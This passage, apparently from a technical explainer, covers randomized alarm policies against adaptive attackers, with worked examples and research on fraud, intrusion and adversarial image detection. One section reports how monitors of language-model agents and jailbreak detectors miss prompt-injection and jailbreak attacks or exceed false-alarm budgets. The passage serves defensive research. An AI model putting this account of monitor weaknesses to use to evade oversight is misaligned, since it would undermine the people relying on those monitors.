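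The catch rate can also change while the defender's loss stays the same. Under the original policy, the detector catches no attackers if they all choose level 2 and half of them if they all choose level 4, but the loss is 0.2525 in both cases. The best fixed rule would also catch none, because attackers would stay at level 2. Comparing two policies therefore requires each policy's false-alarm rate and the most an attacker can gain under it.

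### How the balance shifts with the cost of a false alarm

The defender can lower the gain cap by accepting more false alarms, and each step down adds more of them than the last. Lowering the cap from 4 to 3 means flagging 1.25% of normal inputs. A cap of 2 raises that share to 5.8%, and a cap of 1 raises it to 22.9%. A cap of 0 would require flagging every normal input. How low the defender should set the cap depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

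| Cost of a false alarm | Best gain cap | Normal inputs flagged | Attacks missed | Expected loss | Loss under the best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 22.9% | 58% | 0.203 | 0.2675 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.8% | 84% | 0.2525 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25% | 92% | 0.334 | 0.400 |

When the penalty for a false alarm is 0.5, the alarm probabilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. When the penalty is 3, only level 4 raises an alarm, with probability 1/4. The best fixed rule at that penalty flags nothing. So randomizing sometimes makes a detector worth running when a defender limited to fixed rules would switch it off.

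The best cap is 1 for any false-alarm cost between about 0.14 and 0.65, 2 up to about 2.42, 3 up to about 8.89, and 4 beyond that. A rough estimate of the cost can therefore be enough to choose the best cap. If the true cost is 1, any estimate between 0.65 and 2.42 leads to the best policy. An estimate of 0.5 leads to a cap of 1 instead, which raises the loss by about 21%, to 0.306.

Rarer attacks have the same effect as more harmful false alarms, because the calculation multiplies the number of normal inputs per attack by the harm from a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and fewer than about one input in 81 is an attack, the best cap is 4 and the defender should never raise an alarm. Where attacks are as rare as in Axelsson's installation, a detector is worth running only if a missed attack does far more harm, relative to a false alarm, than in this example.

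### One server and 100 possible accesses

Dritsoula and colleagues worked through a larger case with their own payoffs, which let an attacker keep the reward even after an alarm. A user can access a valuable server up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if there is an alarm, while the defender loses 140 from a false alarm. One user in five is an attacker. The number of accesses by a normal user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20.

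With these payoffs, the random draw has a very simple form. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender uses an unbroken run of thresholds ending at the most rewarding attack, and that each threshold above the lowest in the run gets a probability of

(its reward − the next lower reward) ÷ the cost of an alarm to the attacker.

Here each extra access adds 1 to the reward, so each of these thresholds gets a probability of 1/120. The remaining probability goes either to the lowest threshold in the run or to never raising an alarm. The defender only has to find where the run starts, and the paper's algorithm finds every Nash equilibrium by trying each possible starting point.

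The same kind of calculation gives the starting point. In 1,000 users there are 200 attackers and 800 normal users. Lowering the gain cap by 1 reduces the defender's loss by 200. It also raises the alarm probability by 1/120 for every user above the new cap, which adds a loss of 800 × 140 ÷ 120 = 933 times the share of normal users above it. The defender should therefore keep lowering the cap as long as that share stays below 200 ÷ 933, or 21.4%. About 18.9% of normal users make 24 accesses or more, and 26.1% make 23 or more, so the cap stops at 23.

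The alarm probability is then 0 up to 23 accesses and rises by 1/120 with each further access. For example, an attacker who makes 43 accesses gains 43 and loses 120 with probability 20/120, so the expected net gain is 23, the same as for stopping at 23 accesses. About 12% of attackers make exactly 23 accesses. The others make more, choosing each number in proportion to how often normal users make that many.

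Under the random policy, only about 2% of attackers and 0.45% of normal users raise an alarm, but the attacker's average gain is 23, compared with 100 without a detector. The best fixed rule flags anyone who makes 32 or more accesses, so attackers make 31. It flags slightly fewer normal users (0.31%), but the defender's total loss is about 22% lower under the random policy.

In the four-level example, the steps in reward were also equal, but threshold 3 got twice the probability of threshold 4 because an alarm in that example took away the whole reward. An attacker therefore lost more from an alarm on a large attack than on a small one, so each further step up in reward needed a smaller increase in the alarm probability.

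The thresholds from 24 to 100 take 77/120 of the probability, and the remaining 43/120 goes to never raising an alarm. A user who makes all 100 accesses therefore gets through 36% of the time, which looks odd because hardly any normal user would make that many. Flagging such users more often wouldn't reduce what a well-informed attacker can gain, because making 23 accesses would still be safe, but it would add very few false alarms. Fewer than one normal user in 200,000 makes 40 accesses or more, so a practical defender could always flag users who do and catch any clumsy attackers among them.

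### When the stakes or costs change

Dritsoula and colleagues then raised the value of each access while keeping the attacker's penalty for an alarm at 120. Attackers concentrated on larger attacks and gained more, and the defender did worse. In the extreme case, where a single access is worth much more than the penalty, attackers always attack at full strength even though this always raises an alarm. Dritsoula and colleagues compare them to the owners of fraudulent websites, who may choose the most expensive advertising keywords if the immediate revenue is worth more to them than staying in business.

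With the numbers above, full-strength attacks become worthwhile at a much lower value per access, just above about 1.56. The attacker then gains more from making 100 accesses and certainly raising an alarm than from making 23 and raising none. At a value of 1.6, for example, the full-strength attack yields 160 − 120 = 40, while 23 safe accesses yield 36.8. Some attackers then attack at full strength, and no alarm policy can bring the gain in this example below 40. To reduce it further, the defender has to increase the attacker's loss from an alarm or act before the attacker collects the reward.

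When Dritsoula and colleagues varied the cost of a false alarm instead, the attacker's gain rose in steps, like the best cap in the four-level example. In the 100-access case, the cap stays at 23 for any false-alarm cost between about 115 and 158. They concluded that an attacker needs only a rough idea of this cost to choose the best attack. But the defender's loss keeps rising within each step, because each false alarm costs more even when the policy stays the same.

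*Scalable Optimal Classifiers* solved a variant of this game in which an attacker who raises an alarm gains nothing and also pays a penalty. The penalty is 0 when the number of accesses is a multiple of ten, rises by 30 with each additional access, and returns to 0 at the next multiple. The cap on the attacker's gain is again 23, but the alarm probability no longer rises smoothly with the number of accesses. At 29 accesses the penalty is 270, so an alarm probability of 6 ÷ (29 + 270), or 2%, is enough to deter the attacker. At 30 accesses there is no penalty, so the defender needs a probability of 7 ÷ 30, or 23%. Where the law or the terms of service already punish an attack heavily, the defender can therefore deter attackers with far fewer alarms.

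The full game also includes the second type of attacker described earlier, who prefers few accesses. The first type did better when it made up half of all attackers than when it was alone, because the defender had less reason to guard against it. When the second type made up only 5% of attackers, it too could use more rewarding attacks than before. A rare type of attacker may therefore gain more per attack than a common one.

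### Whether to add a second feature

A defender can also try to improve the detector by measuring a new feature. Dritsoula and colleagues tested this on a small network where each user accesses a valuable server 0, 1 or 2 times. They added the ratio of failed to successful connections elsewhere in the network, which tends to be high for people scanning for weaknesses. 80% of normal users had a low ratio. An attacker gained 1 for each access to the valuable server, plus 4.1 for scanning with a high ratio or 2 for scanning more carefully with a low one. An alarm reduced the attacker's payoff by 1, and a false alarm reduced the defender's payoff by 1.

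They compared four scenarios:

1. The defender uses only the number of accesses, and the attacker knows this.
2. The defender starts using the ratio as well, but the attacker doesn't know and carries on as before.
3. The attacker finds out and adapts, while the defender keeps the rule from the second scenario.
4. Both sides know that the defender uses both features, and both adapt.

The defender did better in the second scenario than in the first, then worse once the attacker found out. In the fourth scenario, the defender still did better than with one feature, but the attacker's response greatly reduced the benefit. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the most useful feature is one that attackers don't know about. If attackers can easily learn about it, the period of high returns may be too short to pay for collecting and maintaining the data.

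The payoffs suggest that the benefit was lost once attackers learned about the new feature. While they are unaware of it, the defender can flag users who combine a high ratio with even one access to the valuable server. An attacker who makes one such access keeps 4.1 + 1 − 1 = 4.1. Once attackers realize that one access is as likely to raise an alarm as two, they might as well make two and keep 5.1.

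In the fourth scenario, the only remaining benefit of the second feature is fewer false alarms. With one feature, the defender's best policy is to flag everyone who makes two accesses, including 9% of normal users. With both features, the defender needs to flag only those who also have a high ratio, including 1.8% of normal users. Attackers gain 5.1 in either case.

This game has only six possible inputs, and its payoffs make the second feature unusually hard to fake. An attacker loses 2.1 in rewards by scanning with a low ratio but only 1 from an alarm, so no attacker would disguise a scan. The defender would keep less of the benefit if attackers could lower their ratio without losing much reward.

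## Fitting the policy to data

In the worked examples, the defender knew how often normal users send each input and what share of inputs are attacks. A real defender has only records, and when inputs have many features, there are far too few records to show how often each input occurs. But with the formula for the alarm probability, the defender only has to choose one gain cap per type of attacker, and a modest sample can be enough for that. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, by Roussillon and Loiseau, gives a method for choosing these caps from a sample.

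### Choosing the cap from a sample

The method, *sample average approximation*, replaces the expected loss with an average over past inputs.

1. Collect *N* past inputs and label each one as normal or as an attack by a particular type of attacker.
2. For each normal record, work out the cost of a false alarm and what the same input would be worth to each type of attacker, both with and without an alarm.
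3. For each type, find the lowest and highest possible cap, which are the most the type could gain if every input raised an alarm and if none did.
4. Choose the caps in these ranges that minimize the average loss. An attack by type *i* counts as a loss of *G*ᵢ, and a normal input *x* counts as *c*(*x*) × *a*(*x*).

Suppose a defender in the four-level example has 20 records, of which two are attacks and 18 are normal inputs. Of the normal inputs, 11 are at level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4.

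| Gain cap | Loss from the 2 attacks | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.08 | 6.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.17 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The sample gives a cap of 2, which is correct. The calculation uses the number of recorded attacks but not what they looked like, because adaptive attackers will not repeat them.

The minimization is again a linear program, but it has one alarm probability for each normal record instead of one for each possible input. With 20 records, it has at most 19 unknowns however many features each record has, so the running time depends on the size of the sample.

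The formula also gives sensible alarm probabilities to inputs that are missing from the records, basing each probability on the input's value to attackers. The full linear program might flag these inputs every time. An unlucky sample can make the cap too high or too low, but no attacker can gain more than the cap as long as the defender has valued the inputs correctly.

### What the convergence theorem promises

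Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the chance of missing the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. An exact answer is possible because one of a limited number of caps always gives the lowest loss, as in the four-level example. In that example, the sample only has to show that the loss falls as the cap goes from 1 to 2 and rises as it goes from 2 to 3.

The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the chance shrinks, so a defender can't use it to decide how many records to collect. A version that gives a rate exists for problems with a single best set of caps and a loss that rises clearly on either side of it. But that rate depends on the true optimum, which the defender doesn't know. A weaker guarantee is that the expected extra loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*, so four times as many records at least halve the bound.

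A small sample can lead the defender to choose a worse cap. If the 20 records had included three attacks and one fewer normal input at level 1, the totals for caps of 1 and 2 would have been 7.08 and 7.17. The defender would have chosen a cap of 1, which raises the true expected loss from 0.2525 to 0.306. When 10% of inputs are attacks, about a third of samples of 20 contain three or more attacks.

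In simulations, the fitted policies were often nearly optimal. One game had four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, giving 524,288 possible inputs. The method never found the exact optimum in this game, but policies fitted to only 100 records had a loss very close to the optimal one. In a simulated bank with 25,692 possible payment amounts, policies fitted to 5,000 records came close to the optimum on average, but for most false-alarm costs they matched it exactly only about a fifth of the time.

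The success with 100 records depended on attacks being common, at 10% of inputs. If a type of attacker never appears in the sample, raising its cap seems to do no harm, so any protection the fitted policy gives against it is accidental. When 0.172% of inputs are attacks, as in the card data below, 84% of 100-record samples contain no attacks, and a policy fitted to such a sample would never raise an alarm. A defender with few recorded attacks should therefore use outside knowledge to set the share of attacks and the mix of types.

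### An illustration with card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau applied the method to the public set of 284,807 credit card payments mentioned earlier, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each payment. In their model, a thief gains the full amount if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount.

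The alarm probability for a €700 payment fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1 as ℓ rose from 0.006 to 0.074. These probabilities correspond to caps of roughly €70 and €630 under the formula 1 − *G* ÷ amount.

With these payoffs, fitting the policy amounts to reading off a percentile. Raising the cap by €1 costs the bank €1 on every fraud. It also lowers the alarm probability of a payment above the cap by 1 ÷ amount, which saves ℓ × amount ÷ amount = ℓ on every such genuine payment. The two balance when

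share of genuine payments above the cap = (frauds per genuine payment) ÷ ℓ.

There are 0.00172 frauds per genuine payment. The bank should therefore set the cap so that 28.7% of genuine payments exceed it if ℓ is 0.006, or 2.3% if ℓ is 0.074. If ℓ is below 0.0017, the bank does best to flag everything.

Roussillon and Loiseau replaced every real fraud in the data with a modelled attacker who knows the policy and responds perfectly to it. Only the number of real frauds affected the result, so the illustration does not show that the policy would have caught real thieves. They describe the payoffs as a simple scenario that a bank could not use as it stands. The data also include the time of each payment and 28 anonymized features, which might help against thieves who cannot choose their inputs freely.

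### Learning while the detector runs

A defender without historical records can start with any caps and adjust them after each input. In the online version of the method, an attack by type *i* lowers that type's cap by 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of inputs so far. A normal input that the policy might have flagged raises the cap responsible by

(1/√*t*) × (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (attacker's gain + attacker's loss).

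In the four-level example, an attack at the hundredth input lowers the cap by 0.1, and a normal input at level 4 raises it by 0.025. The upward and downward steps balance at a cap of 2.

The usual measure of such a method is its *regret*, the extra loss from not having known the best policy at the start. A standard result for this kind of step-by-step adjustment is that the regret over *T* inputs is at most

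*D*²√*T* ÷ 2 + (√*T* − ½) × *L*²,

where *D* is the greatest distance between two possible choices and *L* is how steeply the loss can change from one choice to another. A defender who learns a separate alarm probability for each input has a *D*² equal to the number of inputs. For a defender who learns only the caps, *D* depends on the ranges of the caps.

Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features and one type of attacker, with the same payoffs as in the four-level example. An attack is worth between 1 and 4 if it goes undetected and nothing if it is caught, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1.

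| | Learning every alarm probability | Learning the gain cap |
|---|---|---|
| *D*² | 1,048,576 | 16 |
| *L*² | 16 | 1 |
| Maximum regret over a million inputs | about 524 million | about 9,000 |
| Maximum regret per input | 524 | 0.009 |

This defender can lose at most 4 on any input, so a limit of 524 per input is useless. Bringing the limit down to 4 would take about 17 billion inputs, or about 470 years at 100,000 inputs a day. A 21st feature would double the first bound and leave the second unchanged. More types of attacker would raise the second bound, to about 33,000 with four types.

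Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. In a simulation with 50,000 inputs and four types of attacker, the bound was at least 150,000 and the regret was below 5,000. The caps came close to their best values within about 10,000 inputs, even when 524,288 different inputs were possible.

The method assumes that the defender eventually learns whether each input was an attack, and by which type of attacker. A bank may learn this from customers' complaints, but a company may never discover a successful intrusion. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers a firm that learns only from its own random inspections. How fast it can learn depends on how the inspection probability needed to deter people varies among them. If everyone is deterred at the same probability, regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. If the deterrence points are smoothly spread,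 it grows as √*T*, and if they form separate clusters, as *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates give regrets of about 14, 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a method for cases where the mix of attackers is unknown and changes from round to round. Its regret over *T* rounds grows only as √*T*, because the auditor can list all the policies worth considering without knowing the mix, and then only has to learn which of them does best.

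### When the estimated rewards are wrong

Collecting more records doesn't correct a mistake about what an attack is worth. Suppose the defender in the four-level example values a level 3 attack at 3, but it is really worth 4 to the attacker and does 4 in harm. The alarm probability at level 3 is 1/3, so the attacker gains 2/3 × 4 = 2.67 on average at level 3, compared with 2 at levels 2 and 4. Every attacker switches to level 3. The defender's expected loss is then 0.1 × 2.67 + 0.0525 = 0.319, compared with 0.2675 if the defender had used the right value.

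A cautious defender could value level 3 at 4 to begin with, and flag it half the time.

| Defender's value for level 3 | Loss if it is really worth 3 | Loss if it is really worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2525 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.2675 | 0.2675 |

Caution raises the loss by 0.015 if it is unnecessary and lowers it by 0.052 if it is needed, so it is worthwhile when the chance of the higher value is above 22.5%. An overestimate adds false alarms only on the input concerned, so it does almost no harm if normal users rarely send that input. But a single underestimate can attract every attacker to that input, however rare it is.

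All the attackers moved at once because they had been indifferent between levels 2, 3 and 4. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) finds the same weakness in security games, where a defender protects physical targets. Errors in the model of the attacker matter mainly when they change which of several equally attractive targets the attacker picks. The defender can plan for an attacker who usually, but not always, picks the best target. This changes the allocation of guards only slightly and makes the result much less sensitive to errors, although the absolute improvements were modest.

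In the four-level example, a small error does only a little harm because the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain. If the two differ, even a tiny error can lead every attacker to choose the most harmful of the tied options.

A defender who relies on a fixed rule can be hurt more badly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied linear classifiers facing people who change their features at a cost. For any two different assumptions about these costs, they constructed data for which a perfect classifier exists under each assumption, but any classifier that is perfect under one is no better than a coin toss under the other. They chose the data to produce the worst case, so most real errors would do less damage. They propose listing every plausible cost and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result over the list, and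 they advise keeping it no longer than necessary.

### When the defender sees the attack only through noise

So far, the defender has seen exactly what the attacker sent. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker whose activity is mixed with a normal user's. For example, an attacker might copy stolen files to an employee's Dropbox folder while the detector sees only the total amount uploaded each hour.

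The defender can also have a limit on false alarms instead of a cost. When the attack is directly visible, the defender can find the policy by guessing a cap, applying the formula, and then raising the cap if there are too many false alarms or lowering it if there is room for more. In the four-level example, a limit of 5% gives a cap of about 2.18.

When the attack is mixed with normal activity, the formula no longer applies, because the defender can't tell what the attack was worth. The policy has to set alarm probabilities for the totals so that every possible attack *y* satisfies

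reward(*y*) × (1 − average alarm probability of *y* + normal activity) ≤ *G*.

Suppose the employee uploads either 0 or 1 gigabyte in an hour, with equal probability, and the attacker adds 1 more. A total of 2 never occurs without an attacker, so the defender can always flag it and catch the attacker half the time with no false alarms. To catch more, the defender also has to flag totals of 1, which the employee often produces alone.

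Petrova and colleagues tried two ways of finding such a policy. The first divides each feature into steps and solves a linear program. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so they had to cut the steps per feature from 1,000 with one feature to four with five. Even so, the program took about half an hour with five features and did not finish within 24 hours with ten.

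The second method trains a neural network to output alarm probabilities. In each round, the program searches for the most profitable attack against the current network, then adjusts the network to flag that attack more often, with a penalty for exceeding the false-alarm limit. The final policy is a random mixture of two networks from different rounds. Training took about 3.5 hours with ten features and 14 hours with twenty, and most of that time was spent searching for attacks.

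In tests where the attack was visible, the optimal policy was known almost exactly. With 20 features, the attacker's best gain against the neural network was about 6% higher than against the optimal policy. Against the linear program, it was more than 15% higher with only five features. When the attack was mixed with normal activity, the network's average false-alarm rate on new data was between 4.8% and 5.5%, and the linear program's was between 4.2% and 6.7%. The limit was 5%.

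Petrova and colleagues then used 20,000 real DNS queries, the lookups that translate web names into addresses. An attacker can smuggle data out of a network by encoding it in the names. The best attack they found against their policy gained 58.75, compared with 85.83 against the best of four standard anomaly detectors and 131 against the worst. The attack against their policy would have gained 146.69 if it had always got through, so the policy must have caught it about 60% of the time.

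They searched for this attack by trying 30,000 random inputs. Repeating the search 10,000 times gave almost the same answer each time, but a determined attacker might still find a better attack that random trials miss.

### Keeping to a false-alarm budget on new data

A limit on false alarms is only useful if it still holds once the detector is running. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways to set a threshold from a sample of *n* normal cases. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over possible samples. It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

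(false alarms in the sample + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ budget.

With 100 normal cases and a budget of 5%, this allows four false alarms in the sample. The second keeps the rate within the budget for all but a small share of possible samples, so it has to be stricter.

The first rule also works for a random policy because the false-alarm rate always falls as the cap rises. The defender adds up the alarm probabilities of the sampled inputs instead of counting alarms. If 100 normal records in the four-level example matched the true frequencies exactly, a 5% budget would give a cap of 2.39 instead of 2.18. The difference is a safety margin for the small sample.

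Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied the stricter kind of guarantee to monitors for language-model agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The monitors used probes, small classifiers that compute a score from a model's internal activity. Gao set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence. With a sample of 100 normal cases, the 5% threshold could allow only one false alarm.

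This guarantee needs a minimum amount of data. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *m* independent cases would be 0.95^*m*. This drops below 5% only when *m* reaches 59, so with fewer cases no threshold can be certified, however strict. A 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 cases. One of Gao's four settings, a set of tasks in business software, had only 23 independent normal cases, so the monitor had to abstain.

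Thresholds also failed when there was enough data to set them. In the AgentDojo benchmark, text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack the agent. Gao used 100 normal cases to set the thresholds and tested the monitors on 75 others. With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm budget, the monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. For the monitor with 14 false alarms in 75, Gao calculated that a result this bad had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring if both sets of cases came from the same distribution. The test cases must therefore have differed from the earlier ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a difference.

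The thresholds for a 5% budget held in AgentDojo, but the three main monitors each caught only one or two of 38 attacks. In the other two settings, the monitors that combined probes with visible text stayed within both the 5% and 10% budgets. They caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to flag at the 5% budget, and 74% and 78% at 10%.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with detectors of *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a language model into giving answers it should refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The rate was lower when they set the threshold using equally few prompts from real users, so the size of the sample was not the cause.

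Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but some kinds of attack then got through almost every time, even though the attackers were not adapting to the detector or trying to lower their scores. On one model, the detector caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

Randomizing could fill this gap. Using the more sensitive threshold 71% of the time and raising no alarms otherwise would keep the false-alarm rate at 5.4% and catch 71% of that family. But it would catch at most 71% of every other family, including one that the stricter threshold catches 96% of the time.

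## Running the policy against repeated attempts

The gain cap applies to a single attempt, but most attackers can try again. Their gain from retrying depends mainly on how much they lose when they trigger an alarm and on how long the defender keeps the result of each random draw.

### Free retries

If an alarm blocks the attempt but has no other consequence, an input that the detector flags half the time has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting through within three tries and a 99.9% chance within ten.

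A spammer profits separately from each message that gets through, so the cap per attempt still holds. But an intruder may need to get only one malicious file past a scanner. In the four-level example, where the best one-attempt policy flags level 4 half the time, the intruder needs two tries on average and gains the full 4, as if there were no detector. To keep the expected gain at 2, the defender must flag level 4 with probability 0.933 against an attacker with ten tries, and 0.993 against one with 100.

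Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a random classifier the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They compare a classifier that makes a fresh random draw every time with a copy whose draw stays fixed, so the same input always gets the same answer. If the random classifier is right about an input with probability *p*, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. The fixed copy is either always right about that input, with probability *p*, or always wrong. The two are equally accurate on the first try, but when *p* is 0.5, the random classifier has a 12.5% chance of classifying the input correctly on all three of three tries, while the fixed copy has a 50% chance.

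They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. For each test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They then calculated how often an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image would get at least one wrong answer. The random version became less accurate as the number of tries grew, while the version with fixed noise stayed equally accurate. The random version did worse at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the original defence used.

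Lucas and colleagues tested whether three published defences are easier to fool when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it in advance. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the image to push the classifier towards a mistake. Smoothing was equally robust with fixed and random noise once each vote used about five copies. A second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like the training data, performed almost identically with both. The third, DiffPure, removes the added noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images.

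| DiffPure version | Images still classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed noise pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns, used in turn | 83% |
| Random noise (the original) | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the averaging and the noise removal, and recommend avoiding randomness where possible. The DiffPure figures only partly support this. Holding the noise fixed lowered robustness by 21 percentage points, and with two noise patterns, an attacker who resubmits an image gets a second draw. Holding the noise fixed in smoothing also invalidates its mathematical guarantee, although the measured robustness hardly changed.

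Another argument for a fixed rule is that it is easier to test. With no randomness, an evaluator can search point by point through a small region around an image and compare the result with what a standard attack finds. One fixed defence, which others had already broken, had made mistakes harder to find without removing them. The point-by-point search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of the standard attack found 63%.

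In all these tests, the attacker faced no penalty for a failed attempt, and every error counted the same. Under these conditions, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues saw no need to randomize even for a single attempt. A policy can use alarms to deter an attacker only if setting one off carries a penalty.

### When an alarm ends the attacker's access

Suppose an analyst investigates every alarm and shuts out any attacker for good. Let *a* be the alarm probability of an attack worth *r*, and let *V* be the attacker's expected total gain from repeating it. Each attempt gets through with probability 1 − *a*, and the attacker then collects *r* and is back where they started. So *V* = (1 − *a*)(*r* + *V*), which gives

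*V* = *r*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*.

To keep this total at or below *H*, the defender needs

*a* ≥ *r* ÷ (*r* + *H*).

This is the one-attempt formula with a gain cap of 0 and a loss of *H*, because the attacker now loses all future gains after an alarm. Switching between levels doesn't help the attacker, because at these probabilities any attack gets through with probability *H* ÷ (*r* + *H*) and, if it does, leaves the attacker with *r* + *H*, so its expected value is always *H*.

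| Cap on total gain, *H* | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 41.8% |
| 6 | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% | 20.2% |
| 25 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 5.9% |

With *H* = 6, the share of normal inputs flagged is 0.60/7 + 0.25/4 + 0.10/3 + 0.05 × 2/5 = 20.2%, compared with 5.8% under the one-attempt policy. The one-attempt policy never flags levels 1 and 2, so an attacker could repeat a level 2 attack forever. Flagging those two levels accounts for all the extra false alarms, since level 3 keeps its alarm probability of 1/3 and level 4 drops from 1/2 to 2/5. If the defender can tolerate only about as many false alarms as before, the lowest possible cap on the total is about 25.

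A fixed rule applied to each input separately can't limit how much an attacker gets through in total unless it flags everything, because the attacker can repeat any input the rule allows. Repeated attempts therefore weaken the case for randomizing when the attacker can retry without penalty, and strengthen it when an alarm ends the attacker's access.

Normal users send many inputs too. At a rate of 20.2%, a typical user would set off an alarm about once every five inputs, so automatically blocking users after an alarm would soon lock out nearly everyone. The defender has to check each alarm before blocking anyone and let normal users carry on, as in the login example.

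Deterring repeated attempts also requires new accounts to be expensive enough. If a new account costs *k*, each one earns the attacker up to *H* − *k*, so the defender has to keep *H* at or below *k*. If new accounts are free, the attacker can keep retrying at no cost.

### How long a draw should last

The calculation above assumes a fresh draw for every attempt. A defender could instead draw once per account or once per period, such as a day. Suppose alarms carry no penalty and the attacker has unlimited attempts under the one-attempt policy in the four-level example.

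| When the defender draws | Average gain per attempt if every success pays | Total gain if only one success pays |
|---|---|---|
| For every attempt | 2 | 4 |
| Once, with one threshold for all levels | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Once, separately for each level | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If the defender keeps the same random draw across attempts, the attacker tries level 4, then level 3 if that fails, and stays with the best level that gets through. With one threshold for all levels, the attacker gains as much as if they had seen the draw in advance. Drawing separately for each level is slightly worse for the defender, because an attacker who fails at level 4 still has the usual chance of getting through at level 3. Keeping the draw fixed helps the defender against an attacker who needs only one success, but hurts against one who gains from every success.

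When an alarm ends access, making one random draw per account instead of a fresh draw for each input loses most of the benefit. For example, if attackers plan ten attacks at level 4 against the policy with *H* = 6, fresh draws let only 0.6% of them get through all ten, and the average total is just under 6. With one draw per account, the 60% who survive the first attack survive all ten, and the average total is 24. Drawing once per account also concentrates the false alarms on some normal users, who would set off an alarm every time they sent a level 2 input, while others never would.

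Drawing once per period has a similar problem. Suppose the defender in the login example draws the limit once a day, choosing 10 with probability 0.6 and 6 otherwise, and the attacker can change speed every hour. The attacker can spend the first hour at 9 guesses per second. If there is no alarm, they continue at that speed. If there is one, they take the penalty of 2, switch to a new address and slow to 5. This earns an average of 7.3 per hour instead of 5.

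### Giving the same input the same answer

The defender can also replace the random draw with a number computed from the input and a secret key. This number looks random to anyone without the key, but it is always the same for a given input, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting that input.

But an attacker can change an irrelevant detail, such as a few bytes of padding in a file, and get a new draw. The defender can prevent this by computing the number only from the key and the summary, such as the payment amount. Each draw then stays fixed until the key changes, so the attacker can gradually learn which amounts get through, as in the bottom row of the table above. Changing the key more often limits this, but each change also gives the attacker another try.

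Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) faced the same choice in *Dashed Line Defense* when protecting image classifiers that report a confidence score. An attacker can make small changes to an image and keep those that move the score towards a mistake. The defence confuses this search by reporting a distorted score that follows one of two lines, one rising with the true score and the other falling. The attacker then can't tell whether a lower reported score is progress.

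One version picks the line at random for each query, and another follows a fixed pattern. The two performed almost identically in tests. On one model, both versions had between 60.9% and 72.3% accuracy across four attack methods, compared with 1.6% for the undefended model under the standard attack.

None of the four methods exploited repeated queries, however, and Fu and colleagues explain why the random version would fail against an attacker who did. The attacker sends the same image until two different scores appear. The higher score must come from the rising line, so the attacker can follow that line from then on. Fu and colleagues therefore made the fixed pattern the default. They say the attack takes an average of five queries per image when the two lines are equally likely, but it takes only three, the average number of tosses a fair coin needs to show both faces.

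A fixed pattern can fail if it is too simple. Under an earlier fixed defence, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when the attacker alternated between seeking lower and higher scores. Neither defence changes the classifier's final decision, so for an alarm policy these results apply to what the detector reports besides the alarm. Adding fresh random noise to a displayed score gives little protection, because repeated queries reveal the underlying score.

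### What leaks from a draw that lasts

When the defender uses one random draw for many inputs, an attacker can learn about it from someone else's input. Suppose the defender in the four-level example draws one threshold for the whole day, and an attacker sees someone else's level 3 input get through. The chance of an alarm at level 4 then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the expected gain from a level 4 attack rises from 2 to 3.

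*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two rangers patrol four areas of a wildlife reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Choosing randomly among three patrol schedules gives every area the intended protection. But a poacher who watches one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon.

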